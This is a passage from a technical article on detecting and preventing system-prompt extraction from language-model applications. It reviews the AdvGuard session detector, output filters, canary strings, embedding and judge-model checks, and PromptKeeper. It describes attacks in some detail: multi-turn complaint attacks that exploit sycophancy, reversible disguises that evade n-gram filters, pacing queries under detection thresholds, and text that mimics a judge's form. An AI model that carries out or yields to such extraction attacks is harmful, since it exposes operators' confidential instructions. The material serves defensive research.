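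$$\text{sim}(q_i, q_j) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_j \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity between two query vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and is near 0 when the queries are unrelated. AdvGuard finds the earlier query most similar to the new one. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, it adds an edge between them, with the similarity as the edge's weight.

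The researchers set that threshold by measuring the similarity between each of 10,000 harmless queries and its second-nearest neighbour, then taking the 80th percentile. Raising the threshold to the 95th percentile reduced recall from 99% to 81% because related queries no longer connected. Linking every query to its three nearest neighbours raised the false positive rate on GSM8K from 3.4% to 16.4%, because school mathematics problems resemble each other and the extra edges connect them.

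Connected queries form groups. The second stage gives each group $C$ a score, which is the sum of its edge weights $w_{ij}$:

$$s_C = \sum_{(q_i, q_j) \in C} w_{ij}.$$

A group of 30 queries has 29 edges, because each new query attaches to at most one earlier query. If the edge weights average 0.7, the group's score is 20.3. A customer who asks two related questions about tent pegs produces a group with a score below 1.

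AdvGuard doesn't compare the score with a fixed limit, since normal scores vary from one application to another. It uses Grubbs' test, a standard statistical test for outliers, which measures how far the largest score lies above the average in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$G = \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a session contains ten groups, nine with scores around 1 and one with a score of 20.3. The highest score is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. With ten groups, the highest score would be more than roughly 2.4 standard deviations above the mean by chance less than 1% of the time, so AdvGuard passes the group that scored 20.3 to the third stage.

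Harmless use can also produce a high score. A teacher planning a school trip might ask the camping shop thirty similar questions about tents, and someone polishing an advertisement might ask a writing assistant for thirty revisions. The third stage therefore examines how the similarities are arranged.

Five queries joined by four edges, each with a weight of 0.8, can form a chain or a star. In a chain, each query after the first resembles the one before it, as when a conversation drifts from one question to the next. In a star, the other four queries all resemble the first, as when someone keeps rewording one request. Both groups score $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, so no test of the sum could distinguish them.

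AdvGuard makes the difference visible by converting each group into its line graph. Each edge of the original graph becomes a point, and two points are linked if their edges share a query. The chain's four edges become four points in a row with three links between them. The star's four edges all meet at the first query, so all four points are linked to each other, which makes six links.

A graph convolutional network, a neural network that works on points and links, then classifies the line graph. It starts with the edge weights as the points' values and repeatedly mixes each point's value with those of its neighbours. In the most common version of such a network, one round of mixing gives point $i$ the value

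$$x_i' = \sum_{j} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}},$$

where $j$ runs over the point itself and its neighbours, and $d$ is the number of neighbours a point has plus one. In the star, every point has $d = 4$ and keeps its value of 0.80. In the chain, the two end points drop to 0.73 and the two middle points rise to 0.86. Trained weights then turn such differences into a verdict. AdvGuard's network has three such layers, averages the final values of all the points and labels the group as harmless or malicious. If the label is malicious, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

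Nayan and colleagues point out that neither shape is malicious in itself. The teacher's questions about tents could easily form a star. The network has to learn from labelled examples which arrangements of strong and weak similarities usually come from attackers.

### How much the session adds

The researchers also mixed attacks into real conversations from three public collections, OASST1, ChatAlpaca and WildChat, where legitimate follow-up questions also resemble each other. AdvGuard caught every attack query, with false positive rates of 1.3% to 3.4%, while the two general screens caught 85% to 90%.

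Removing stages showed where the improvement came from. The query classifier alone had a recall of 69%. Adding the similarity graph and the outlier test raised recall to 100% on all three collections. The graph network then cut the false positive rate on WildChat from 6.7% to 3.2%.

Most of the gain therefore comes from the session history, and summing the similarities is enough to get most of it, even though a sum can't distinguish a chain from a star. Nayan and colleagues call the graph network "necessary, not optional" because, in another test, a simpler network without the links averaged only 40% accuracy. But 40% accuracy in a choice between two labels suggests that the simpler network wasn't working properly. A developer with little time could reasonably build the first two stages, then check whether the false alarms are bad enough to justify the third.

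AdvGuard's false positive results on OASST1 don't fit its design. The system blocks a query as soon as the classifier flags it, so later stages can't undo a false alarm. Yet the classifier alone had a false positive rate of 11.5%, and the complete system had a rate of zero. The researchers may have scored the stages separately. Running all three stages together should produce at least as many false alarms as running the classifier alone.

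AdvGuard detected attack families absent from its training data with an average recall of 99.98% and no false positives. Its graph network was trained on three families and tested on the fourth, with each family held out in turn. However, the test used complete graphs, half of them harmless, rather than single queries from a stream where most are harmless. The result shows that a new attack's graph, once formed, looks like those of old attacks, but it doesn't show how many queries got through while the graph was forming.

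The tests with adaptive attackers are more informative because they measure what the attacker obtained. Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between four open models and two attack programs, PLeak and LeakAgent, which could revise their queries in response to replies and refusals. Without a defence, the programs recovered the exact system prompt in 73% to 95% of cases. With AdvGuard, they did so in at most 1% of cases, and the whole prompt appeared somewhere in the recovered text in at most 9%. AdvGuard's results were close to those of the best alternatives tested, some of which need access to the model or its replies.

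The attack programs adapted to refusals, but nobody had trained them to evade AdvGuard. The PLeak test also favoured the defence. PLeak searches for attack queries using shadow models, so a careful attacker could try thousands of candidates on those models and send the target only the best few. The researchers sent every candidate to the target, which gave AdvGuard a long series of similar queries.

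The four models were GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and small versions of Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. AdvGuard doesn't process replies, so the model's size doesn't affect how it scores a given query. Size does affect which queries an adaptive attacker sends next. A large current model might refuse more often, which would help AdvGuard by making the attacker send more queries. Or it might carry out a single well-made request more faithfully, without giving AdvGuard that advantage.

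Every query in the evaluation was in English, so the experiments didn't test how the classifier and the embedding model would handle an attacker who switched languages between attempts.

Finally, the method depends on knowing who sent each query. AdvGuard cannot link separate accounts, and it assumes that all of one person's queries arrive in one session and in the right order. A company whose employees log in can probably meet that condition, but the camping shop's chat window is open to anyone, so a visitor who opens a new private browser window looks like a new customer.

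### When a few queries are enough

AdvGuard's later stages run only once a group contains 30 related queries. The researchers chose this threshold because shorter histories gave poor results, as one of their test cases shows.

| Queries required before the graph stages act | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 71.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 0.4% |
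| 30 | 98.0% | 0.0% |

The 98.0% recall in the last row means AdvGuard caught 1,300 of 1,326 attacks and missed 26. That rate is excellent for detecting long campaigns, but 26 misses are far too many when a single good query can extract the system prompt.

An attacker can also evade part of AdvGuard by spreading queries over several days. AdvGuard clears its graph at a fixed interval to save memory, and the paper suggests an interval of 24 hours. At that setting, someone who sends 25 related queries a day would never trigger the graph stages, although the classifier would still score each query. The outlier test needs at least three groups to compare, and the paper does not explain what happens when a session consists entirely of extraction attempts that form one group.

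Few attackers need close to 30 queries. Yang and colleagues' seven-in-ten test of commercial applications implies that one well-chosen query would often have been enough.

*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-message attack on a question-answering assistant for news, medicine, law and finance, tested with ten models from 2023 and 2024. The assistant's system prompt held the developer's instructions and two retrieved documents. In the first message, the attacker asked an ordinary question and added a request for the prompt. In the second, the attacker complained that the model had not complied and repeated the request, exploiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user objects.

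The first message succeeded in 17.7% of attempts on average, and the second raised this to 86.2%. For GPT-4, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. In these figures, a leak of the documents counts as a success even if the instructions stayed hidden. The rate of leaks that included the instructions rose from about 10% to 79% for the seven commercial models.

This work is often cited as evidence that detectors must follow whole conversations, but it supports that claim less well than it seems to. In a smaller test, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the first message with an ordinary question, so that no earlier attempt preceded the complaint, and the complaint still succeeded 57.5% of the time. The conversation helped, but much of the effect came from the wording of that one message, which openly asked for the prompt. A classifier trained on leakage can recognise such requests. AdvGuard's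 first stage, working alone, caught 96.4% of the queries in the collection released by Agarwal and colleagues. However, Nayan and colleagues don't name the data they used to train that stage, so it may have included some of those queries.

For short attacks, a session detector of this kind is only as good as its query classifier, whose recall was above 95% on collections of known requests and 69% on the mixture that included automated attacks. If an attacker tries five different queries and the classifier has an independent 69% chance of catching each one, it catches all five only 16% of the time ($0.69^5$), so at least one gets through 84% of the time. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because a classifier that misses one query will probably miss similar ones, and an attacker who finds a wording that passes can reuse it.

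A rival who infers the discount ceiling from ordinary price enquiries is even harder to stop by screening inputs. Output2prompt needed 64 replies to normal queries, and a rival could spread those queries over many topics and several days. The classifier would give each query a low score, and the graph would connect them only if they resembled each other more than normal questions do.

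## Comparing the reply with the protected text

A reply check can examine the text that the customer is about to read, which an input classifier never receives. The checks that need the least compute search the reply for the protected words, while others use more compute to compare its meaning with that of the protected text.

Suppose most of the camping shop's parcels arrive within three days, but customers have complained about a few late ones. The shop adds a rule to the assistant's prompt: "Never quote a delivery date earlier than five working days after payment." It would rather customers not know that it pads its estimates. The assistant then leaks a paraphrase of the rule to one customer: "Delivery dates must be at least five working days after payment." Another customer gets a harmless reply: "Your order arrives five working days after payment." A useful check would flag the first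 reply and pass the second.

### Exact copies and shared runs of words

The simplest check searches the reply for a protected sentence. To keep trivial differences from hiding a copy, the program first normalises both texts. It converts them to lower case, deletes punctuation and reduces every stretch of white space to a single space. Writing $N$ for this step, the check flags a reply $r$ if

$$N(s) \text{ is a substring of } N(r) \text{ for at least one protected sentence } s.$$

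Zhang and colleagues scored their attacks with a similar formula but required every sentence of the prompt to appear. A detector should flag a reply that contains even one, because one leaked sentence can be the whole secret. Exact matching almost never raises a false alarm on a long sentence, but it misses the leak if the model changes a single word, such as "earlier" to "sooner".

Shared n-grams tolerate such changes. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of all runs of $n$ consecutive words in a text $x$, the check counts the runs that the reply and the protected text $p$ have in common:

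$$o_n(r,p) = |G_n(r) \cap G_n(p)|.$$

The delivery rule has 12 words and therefore eight 5-grams. A copy that replaces "earlier" with "sooner" still contains three of them. The reworded leak and the harmless reply each contain only one, "five working days after payment". A threshold of one shared 5-gram flags both replies, and a threshold of two flags neither.

A different $n$ doesn't help. Both replies share four 2-grams, three 3-grams and two 4-grams with the rule, and neither shares a 6-gram. The replies differ in the words "must be at least", which aren't in the rule.

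Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of such a filter in 2023. Their version returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared at least one 5-gram with the secret prompt. It cut the success rate of their original attack, which relied on word-for-word copying, to 0% on Vicuna-1.5-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They then adapted the attack by having the model disguise its output reversibly, with a symbol between the words or a simple cipher. The filter still stopped nearly everything on Alpaca-7B, the weakest of the three models in this second test. The attack recovered 24% to 46% of prompts on Vicuna-1.3-33B, depending on the test set, and 68% to 80% on Llama-2-chat-70B. The filter did worse on the larger models because they were better at following the instruction to disguise the text.

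Almost all the successes came from the symbols, since none of the three models could apply the cipher reliably. A filter that deleted symbols during normalisation would have caught many of these leaks, so a careful version would do better than these figures. But Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of possible disguises is vast, and an attacker could easily use filler words instead of symbols. They measured only attacks, so their results don't show how many harmless replies a one-match rule would block.

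Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested an output filter as part of a framework called SPE-LLM. The filter replaces a reply with a fixed refusal if the reply contains the whole system prompt or more than a set number of consecutive words from it. They compared the filter with two defences that only add text to the prompt. The "instruction defence" appends safety instructions, and the "sandwich defence" places them before and after the original prompt. The table gives the range of attack success rates across three kinds of attack query and three sets of prompts.

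| Model | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon-3 7B | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 0.5–7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

The two prompt-based defences depend on the model following instructions, and they often failed on Gemma-2. The filter is ordinary code and did reasonably well on every model. These results need caution for two reasons. The paper's references suggest that its "Gemma-2" is TxGemma, a variant for drug research, which may follow such instructions less well than the standard model. The instruction defence also has the same success rate against all three attacks in every row of results, which suggests that one measurement was entered three times.

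The filter's worst results on the three open models all came from the set with the shortest prompts, which are often only a sentence or two. This fits the rule, because when a prompt is barely longer than the limit, changing one word can leave no matching run long enough to trigger the filter.

All the attacks also asked for a word-for-word copy, which is the easiest kind of leak for a filter to catch. The results of Das and colleagues therefore agree with the first half of Zhang and colleagues' experiment but have no bearing on the second half.

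### Words in the same order, with gaps

A subsequence keeps words in their original order but allows other words in between. The longest common subsequence, or LCS, of two texts is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. A program can find its length by filling in a table. If $L(i,j)$ is the length for the first $i$ words of the protected text and the first $j$ words of the reply, then

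$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,j-1)+1 & \text{if the two words match,}\\ \max\big(L(i-1,j),\,L(i,j-1)\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $L = 0$ when either text is empty. The final entry divided by the length of the protected text gives a score between 0 and 1, known as ROUGE-L recall. Comparing a 12-word rule with a 200-word reply takes 2,400 steps, which is still trivial next to the work of generating the reply.

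Researchers usually use this score to judge attacks, and *PSM* (2025) sets the same 90% threshold as Zhang and colleagues. A detector with that threshold would catch only the lightly edited copy of the delivery rule.

| Reply | Shared 5-grams | LCS |
|---|---|---|
| The rule with "sooner" for "earlier" (leak) | 3 of 8 | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| "Delivery dates must be at least five working days after payment" (leak) | 1 of 8 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
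| "Your order arrives five working days after payment" (harmless) | 1 of 8 | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| "A delivery takes five working days after payment" (harmless) | 1 of 8 | 7 of 12 (58%) |

A threshold of 45% would separate the second reply from the third. However, the harmless answer in the last row, which says how long a delivery takes, scores higher than the reworded leak because it happens to contain "a" and "delivery" in the same order as the protected text.

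The LCS has one advantage over n-grams. Symbols or filler words inserted between the words of a copied prompt break every 5-gram but leave the subsequence intact. The disguise that beat Zhang and colleagues' filter would score close to 100%, provided the program treats the symbols as separate words. They didn't test the LCS as a filter, so this follows only from the formula. Reversing the word order does defeat the LCS. For example, the delivery rule written backwards has an LCS of one word with the original.

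The tolerance for gaps also causes false alarms in long replies. A 500-word answer about shipping may well contain "a", "delivery", "date", "than", "five", "days", "after" and "payment" in that order, spread over several paragraphs. Sliding a window of perhaps 20 words along the reply and keeping the highest score helps prevent this. The program should also score each protected sentence separately. If it compared the reply with a whole prompt of 600 words, a perfect copy of the delivery rule would match only 2% of the prompt.

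### Canary strings

The checks so far search for text that the prompt would contain anyway. A canary string is a marker that the developer adds to the prompt only to detect leaks.

The documentation of Rebuff, an open-source toolkit from Protect AI, describes how to detect leaks with a canary word. One function inserts the word into the prompt and returns the modified prompt and the word. The application sends this prompt to the model, and a second function searches the finished reply for the word. If the word appears, Rebuff can store an embedding of the user's query to help it recognise similar attempts later.

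LangChain, a toolkit for building language model applications, documents an example in which the model writes the canary 55e8813b into a database command. The command converts the string to another notation, so a check on the database's answer would miss it. An application with tools should therefore check what the model sends to them as well as what the user sees.

Rebuff is useful as an example but not as a product to install today. AppSec Santa, a security tool review site, reports that Protect AI made the last release in January 2024 and archived the project in May 2025. A December 2025 listing by Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, dates the last code change to 7 August 2024. Even while Rebuff was active, its documentation called it a prototype. Developers lose little by not using it, because a canary check takes only a few lines of code.

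The string has to be random. If the camping shop chose "marmot", a customer who asked about wildlife in the Alps could trigger a false alarm. Rebuff uses eight hexadecimal characters by default, so an order number of the same length would match by chance about once in $16^8$, or 4.3 billion, replies. Vigil, another open-source toolkit, uses 16 characters.

The canary should also change often. Vigil generates a new one for each conversation. If the shop used the same canary for a year, an attacker who had seen it once could tell the model to leave it out, or type it into the chat to trigger false alarms. With a new canary for each conversation and a record of which conversation had which, the shop could also trace a prompt that turned up online to the conversation that leaked it.

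The hard part of canary checks turned out to be placing the canary. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested the checks in Vigil and Rebuff on a document assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo. They used 11,000 extraction queries, split evenly into eleven classes, after verifying that the queries made the assistant leak its instructions.

| Canary check | Share of attacks detected, by class |
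|---|---|
| Vigil, canary before the instructions (default) | 0% |
| Vigil, canary between two sentences | 0% |
| Rebuff, canary before the instructions (default) | 0–1% |
| Rebuff, with a line telling the model when to output the canary | 41–94% |

The default checks failed because the model printed its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the canary as part of those instructions. Both tools also surround the canary with punctuation like the comment marks in code, and in manual tests Vigil's marks seemed to make the model skip the text inside them.

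Rebuff's results improved when Gakh and Bahsi ended the prompt with a line telling the model that the canary was a secret to include only if someone asked for it or for the instructions. The results averaged 72% across the equally sized classes, and the lowest was 41%, for direct requests for the prompt. False alarms were rare. When the researchers combined this check with several others, so that a canary hit alone was enough to raise an alarm, the combination flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless queries, so the canary caused false alarms on at most 1.6%.

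The added line changes the meaning of a hit, though. A hit on a bare canary shows that the model copied text from its prompt. With the added line, the model outputs the canary when it classifies a message as a request for the instructions, and it might do so without disclosing any of them. A hit is still a good reason to look at the conversation, but the check now depends partly on how the model classifies messages.

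Failing to find a canary is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose the shop collects 200 suspicious conversations, of which 100 contain a leak. A canary with 72% recall and no false alarms detects 72 of the leaks. Of the 128 conversations it doesn't flag, 28 (22%) contain a leak. A default canary that detects only 1% of leaks leaves 199 conversations unflagged, of which 99 contain a leak, almost the same proportion as in the original 200.

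A canary may also miss a leak from another part of the prompt. If the assistant reveals only the delivery rule, a marker at the top of the prompt won't appear in the reply. The shop could write the marker into the rule as a reference number ("delivery policy 7f3a91c2"). This might look more like part of the instructions than a string between comment marks does, but the shop would have to test that guess on its own model.

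Gakh and Bahsi note that searching for a canary takes less computation than searching for a prompt of 3,000 characters, but that comparing the text directly still works when the model omits the canary. Since both methods take little computation, there is little reason to use only one. Neither method detects the leak when the model encodes its whole reply.

### Comparing meanings

All these checks compare strings of characters, so they fail when the model rewords the prompt, since two sentences can give the same instruction without sharing a word. Translation is the extreme case, and even a canary reveals a translated leak only if the model copies the marker into the translation.

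An embedding check compares meanings. It uses the cosine similarity by which AdvGuard links queries, but applies it to the protected sentence $p$ and each sentence $s$ of the reply, and keeps the highest value:

$$S(r,p) = \max_{s \in r} \text{sim}(s,p).$$

The shop computes the embedding of $p$ once, then runs the small embedding model once for each reply. But embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, and a good reply is usually on the same topic as the prompt.

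*LeakAgent* (2024), which describes an attack program of the same name, gives three examples in which a person scored how much of the prompt each reply revealed.

| Reply | Person | Embedding | Judge model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist: nearly the whole prompt, in the first person | 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
| Web consultant: full copy with extra text around it | 1.0 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.808 |
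| Doctor: introduces itself in its role | 0.2 | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.461 |

The doctor's reply has the highest embedding score, so any threshold that flags the other two replies would also flag it. ROUGE-L does better here, but three examples chosen to promote another measure in the paper can't show which score is best. That measure counts the word changes needed to turn one text into the other. It uses a sliding window, so the extra text around the consultant's copy doesn't lower the copy's score.

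The person's score of 0.2 is also debatable. The doctor's reply repeats a run of 15 words from its prompt, about medical imaging and machine learning, and Zhang and colleagues' filter would have blocked it. Whether that is a leak depends on whether the developer wanted to hide those words. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) argues more generally that the extent of a partial leak depends on context, and that neither surface overlap nor cosine similarity measures it well. The paper therefore uses a cosine threshold only as a baseline for its own detector.

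The same weakness casts some doubt on the output filter's worst result in SPE-LLM, the 32% attack success rate on very short prompts. Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the embedding similarity between prompt and reply was at least 0.9. Some of the 32% may be reworded leaks that the filter missed, but others may be replies in which the model only introduced itself in its role, as the doctor did.

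Vigil has a different embedding check, which compares the reply with the user's question and needs no protected text. It works only if an attack produces a reply further in meaning from the question than a normal reply is. Gakh and Bahsi found that the scores for harmless queries were scattered between 0 and 1, which left no usable threshold.

Embeddings are more useful for detecting translated leaks. A multilingual embedding model is trained to give a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) uses this to compare queries in any language with a fixed collection of English jailbreak prompts, without translating the queries or training a new model. The shop could compare replies with its English delivery rule in the same way. But the paper's method is designed to recognise attacks in incoming queries, and it doesn't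 address harmless replies on the same subject as the protected text. A harmless Japanese answer about delivery times would be as hard to tell from a leak as an English one.

Another option is to translate the reply into English and then run the checks that need little compute. In Zhang and colleagues' extraction from Claude 3, one 19-word sentence of the public prompt, about giving short answers to simple questions, had four words changed after translation back from French. Its LCS with the original is 15 of 19 words (79%), so a 90% threshold misses it, but it still shares four 5-grams. Translation from Japanese would probably change more, and a model that rewords the prompt before translating it would defeat this method too.

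### A second model as judge

The most expensive check uses another language model to judge whether the reply leaks the protected text. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), the judge is GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It receives the system prompt, the user's query and the reply, and answers either "Leakage" or "No Leakage". Its instructions define leakage to include exact copies, fragments, paraphrases, encoded versions, confidential values such as keys, and any information that could help someone reconstruct the prompt. Human reviewers labelled a random sample of replies by the same criteria to check the judge's verdicts.

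Such a judge can draw distinctions the other checks can't. A capable model would probably tell the two delivery replies apart, because "must be at least" states a minimum and "your order arrives" gives an estimate. It can also read a Japanese reply and may recognise text in a common encoding.

A judge's verdict depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. The judge in *PSM* gives a score of 1 if the extracted text contains a paraphrase of the system prompt and 0 if it doesn't fully preserve the prompt's meaning. If the assistant revealed only the delivery rule from a long prompt, that judge should give a 0 and miss the leak, while the judge in the encoding study should answer "Leakage". However, the encoding study's broader definition, applied literally, would also flag the harmless reply, because any delivery estimate could help a patient customer work out the rule.

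Both papers use their judges to score experiments, where a slow verdict does no harm. In a live application, every reply would need a second model call that includes the protected text, and if another company runs the judge, the shop has to trust that company with the secret. A practical compromise is to give the judge only the delivery rule, not the whole prompt, and to call it only when a simple text comparison finds some overlap. The shop would then pay for fewer calls, but a translated leak could pass the comparison and never reach the judge.

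The judge is also a language model that reads text an attacker can influence. Rebuff has a similar component that scores users' queries, and Gakh and Bahsi found that some attacks made GPT-3.5-turbo print its scoring instructions instead of a score. GPT-4o resisted those attacks, but when a query ended with text that imitated the layout of the scoring form, it scored a harmless sentence instead of the real query. They argue that a better model wouldn't fix this because the fault is in the form. They recommend removing line breaks and field labels from the user's text before inserting it into the form.

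A judge that reads the conversation has the same weakness. Leaving out the query doesn't fully remove it, because an attacker can get the first model to write the misleading text into its reply. The application should at least treat anything other than a clear verdict as an alarm.

### Echoed text and streamed replies

Some matches come from the customer. Suppose someone writes, "A friend says delivery takes five working days after payment. Is that right?" and the assistant repeats the phrase in its answer. The reply shares a 5-gram with the rule, but the customer has learned no wording that they hadn't typed themselves. A program can allow for this by ignoring runs that already appear in the user's messages $u$:

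$$o_n(r,p,u) = |(G_n(r) \cap G_n(p)) \setminus G_n(u)|.$$

The score for this reply drops from one to zero. The shop could subtract its public delivery page in the same way, which would also clear the harmless reply from the start of this section. But if the page contains the phrase "five working days after payment", the reworded leak's score drops to zero too.

The correction also misses leaks in which the reply confirms a guess. If a customer types the entire rule and asks whether it is in the instructions, "yes" is a leak, although the reply contains no protected text. Only a judge that reads the question can detect it. Leaving echoes in the score isn't safe either, because it opens a side channel. Jiang and colleagues describe an attacker who makes the model repeat a guessed prompt and treats a blocked reply as confirmation that the guess was right.

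Rebuff's canary check runs on the finished reply, but many chat applications stream each word as the model writes it, so the customer may have read the leak before the check runs. In that case, the check is useful only for recording the leak.

An n-gram check can work on a streamed reply if the application holds back each word until the next four have arrived and passed the check. When the assistant writes the reworded leak, the matching 5-gram is complete at the eleventh word. By then the customer has seen "Delivery dates must be at least", but not the number. If the model writes 20 words a second, the delay is a fifth of a second.

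Other checks need a longer delay. A 90% LCS threshold on the delivery rule requires 11 matching words, so the application must hold back at least a full sentence. An embedding check also works on complete sentences. If a judge runs only after a 200-word reply is complete, the customer looks at an empty screen for ten seconds, plus the judge's own running time.

With a canary, the delay in detecting a leak depends on where the canary is in the prompt. If the model copies the prompt from the beginning, a canary in the first line lets the check stop the stream before any instruction appears. The version of Rebuff's check that worked best for Gakh and Bahsi had its canary in the last line, so in a streamed reply it could have detected such a leak only after the customer had seen the rest of the prompt.

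## Testing whether a reply depends on the hidden prompt

Checks that compare texts catch a leak only when the reply resembles the prompt in wording or meaning, so they can't detect a rival who rebuilds the camping shop's prompt from ordinary answers. PromptKeeper, a detector designed for this problem, uses the model's token probabilities to test whether a reply carries any information about the prompt.

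### Rebuilding a prompt from ordinary answers

Output2prompt, the reconstruction program from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, is a language model with 222 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 25,000 machine-written system prompts, each paired with 64 short replies that GPT-3.5 gave under that prompt. GPT-3.5 was responding to four harmless requests, such as asking the assistant to describe itself or to suggest situations where it could help.

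The earlier similarity score of 96.7 comes from a test on general instructions. On system prompts, the results depend heavily on how closely the prompt resembles the training data. BLEU, in the third column, measures how many phrases two texts share, up to a maximum of 100.

| System prompts tested | Cosine similarity | BLEU | GPT-4o expects similar outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, like the training data | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99.0% |
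| Real prompts from the GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 | 65.5% |
| Role descriptions | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77.2% |

The reconstructions of the real prompts shared few phrases with the originals, but GPT-4o judged that 19 of the 29 would probably make a model behave similarly. The program also worked on GPT-4's replies without retraining, with a similarity of 97.2 on machine-written prompts.

Reconstruction may not recover the exact text of examples in a prompt, and it misses instructions that the collected replies never reflect. The developers describe a prompt that makes a model act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and as a technologist afterwards. If no one types the keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian role. The camping shop's discount ceiling would be similarly hard to find with general questions, since it affects only conversations about price.

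The output2prompt paper concludes that detection and filtering can't stop its method, but it does not test any detector that uses token probabilities. It also considers an attacker who sends no queries and works from replies that other users have published. An input classifier or session detector could not stop this attack. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* describes a method suited to that case, since it needs the replies but not the questions that prompted them.

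### Two hypotheses about one reply

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *Safeguarding System Prompts for LLMs*, start from the strictest possible definition of a leak, under which a reply $r$ leaks the prompt $p$ if it contains any information about $p$, however small or well hidden. They express this with the mutual information $I(r;p)$, which is zero when the reply contains no information about the prompt. They use such a strict definition because an attacker's guess shows only what that attacker managed to extract, and a better attacker might extract more from the same reply.

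PromptKeeper then chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: I(r;p) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: I(r;p) = 0.$$

PromptKeeper's null hypothesis, $H_0$, is that a reply leaks the hidden prompt. A statistical test keeps the null hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong enough, so PromptKeeper treats a reply as a leak by default.

This choice reverses the usual meaning of "false positive". In the paper, a positive result means that the test has declared a reply safe.

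| What happens | The paper's term | Usual term for a leak detector |
|---|---|---|
| A leak passes as safe | False positive | False negative, or miss |
| A leak triggers an alarm | True negative | True positive |
| A harmless reply passes | True positive | True negative |
| A harmless reply triggers an alarm | False negative | False positive |

The significance level $\alpha$ is the share of leaks that the developer allows the test to miss, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the test aims for a recall of 95%. It does not measure the share of honest customers who get a worse answer. Below, "false alarm" means a harmless reply that PromptKeeper flags.

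For a given $\alpha$, the best test compares how probable the reply is under each hypothesis. Let $f_{\text{leak}}$ be the distribution of leaking replies and $f_{\text{safe}}$ the distribution of replies that carry no information about the prompt. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(r) = \frac{f_{\text{leak}}(r)}{f_{\text{safe}}(r)}.$$

The test classifies the reply as safe when $\Lambda(r) < c$, where $c$ is chosen so that a leak passes with probability $\alpha$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same $\alpha$ lets more harmless replies pass.

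### Replacing the reply with one number

Nobody can write down the distribution of every reply a language model might give. PromptKeeper avoids the problem by reducing each reply to its mean log-likelihood $\ell(r \mid p,q)$, the average log-probability of its tokens when the prompt $p$ and the user's query $q$ are both in the context. The ratio becomes

$$\tilde\Lambda(r) = \frac{g_{\text{leak}}\big(\ell(r \mid p,q)\big)}{g_{\text{safe}}\big(\ell(r \mid p,q)\big)},$$

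where $g_{\text{leak}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are distributions of a single number. The model has already computed the token probabilities in order to write the reply, so the check adds almost no work.

A model gives its words higher probabilities when it copies or translates text from its context than when it writes freely, because fewer words would fit. A mean log-likelihood of −0.40 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 67% ($e^{-0.40}$), and −0.80 to about 45%.

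Before the application goes live, PromptKeeper collects sample replies of both kinds and computes their mean log-likelihoods. It then fits a normal distribution to each set, which requires only a mean and a variance. A developer does this once for each system prompt.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees the best test for the full distributions, but not for this simplified version. A high mean log-likelihood shows that a reply is predictable, not that it depends on the prompt. For example, "Thank you for your order, and have a lovely day!" is predictable with or without a system prompt. A detector could correct for this by running the model again without the prompt and subtracting the reply's log-likelihood from that run, but PromptKeeper doesn't do this.

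### Choosing the cut

Suppose the camping shop finds that prompt-dependent replies have a mean log-likelihood of −0.40 on average and harmless ones −0.80, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. When the standard deviations are equal, the ratio rises steadily with $\ell$, so the test amounts to a single cut. Replies above it count as leaks. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut lies 1.645 standard deviations below the leaks' mean:

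$$-0.40 - 1.645 \times 0.10 \approx -0.56.$$

The threshold is about 2.36 standard deviations above the mean for harmless replies, so about 99% of them pass. At this threshold, the shop catches 95% of leaks.

If the mean is instead −0.40 for leaking replies and −0.60 for harmless ones, and both standard deviations are 0.15, the cut moves to about −0.65, which is below the average harmless reply. The test still catches 95% of leaks, but it also flags 62% of harmless replies. A reply just above the cut is flagged even though its score is almost four times as probable under the harmless distribution as under the leaking one.

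If $d$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, the share of harmless replies that pass is

$$\Phi(d - z_{1-\alpha}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for $\alpha = 0.05$. The first example has $d = 4$ and the second has $d = 1.33$. The next table applies the formula at four significance levels from the range of 0.01 to 0.5 that Jiang and colleagues tried.

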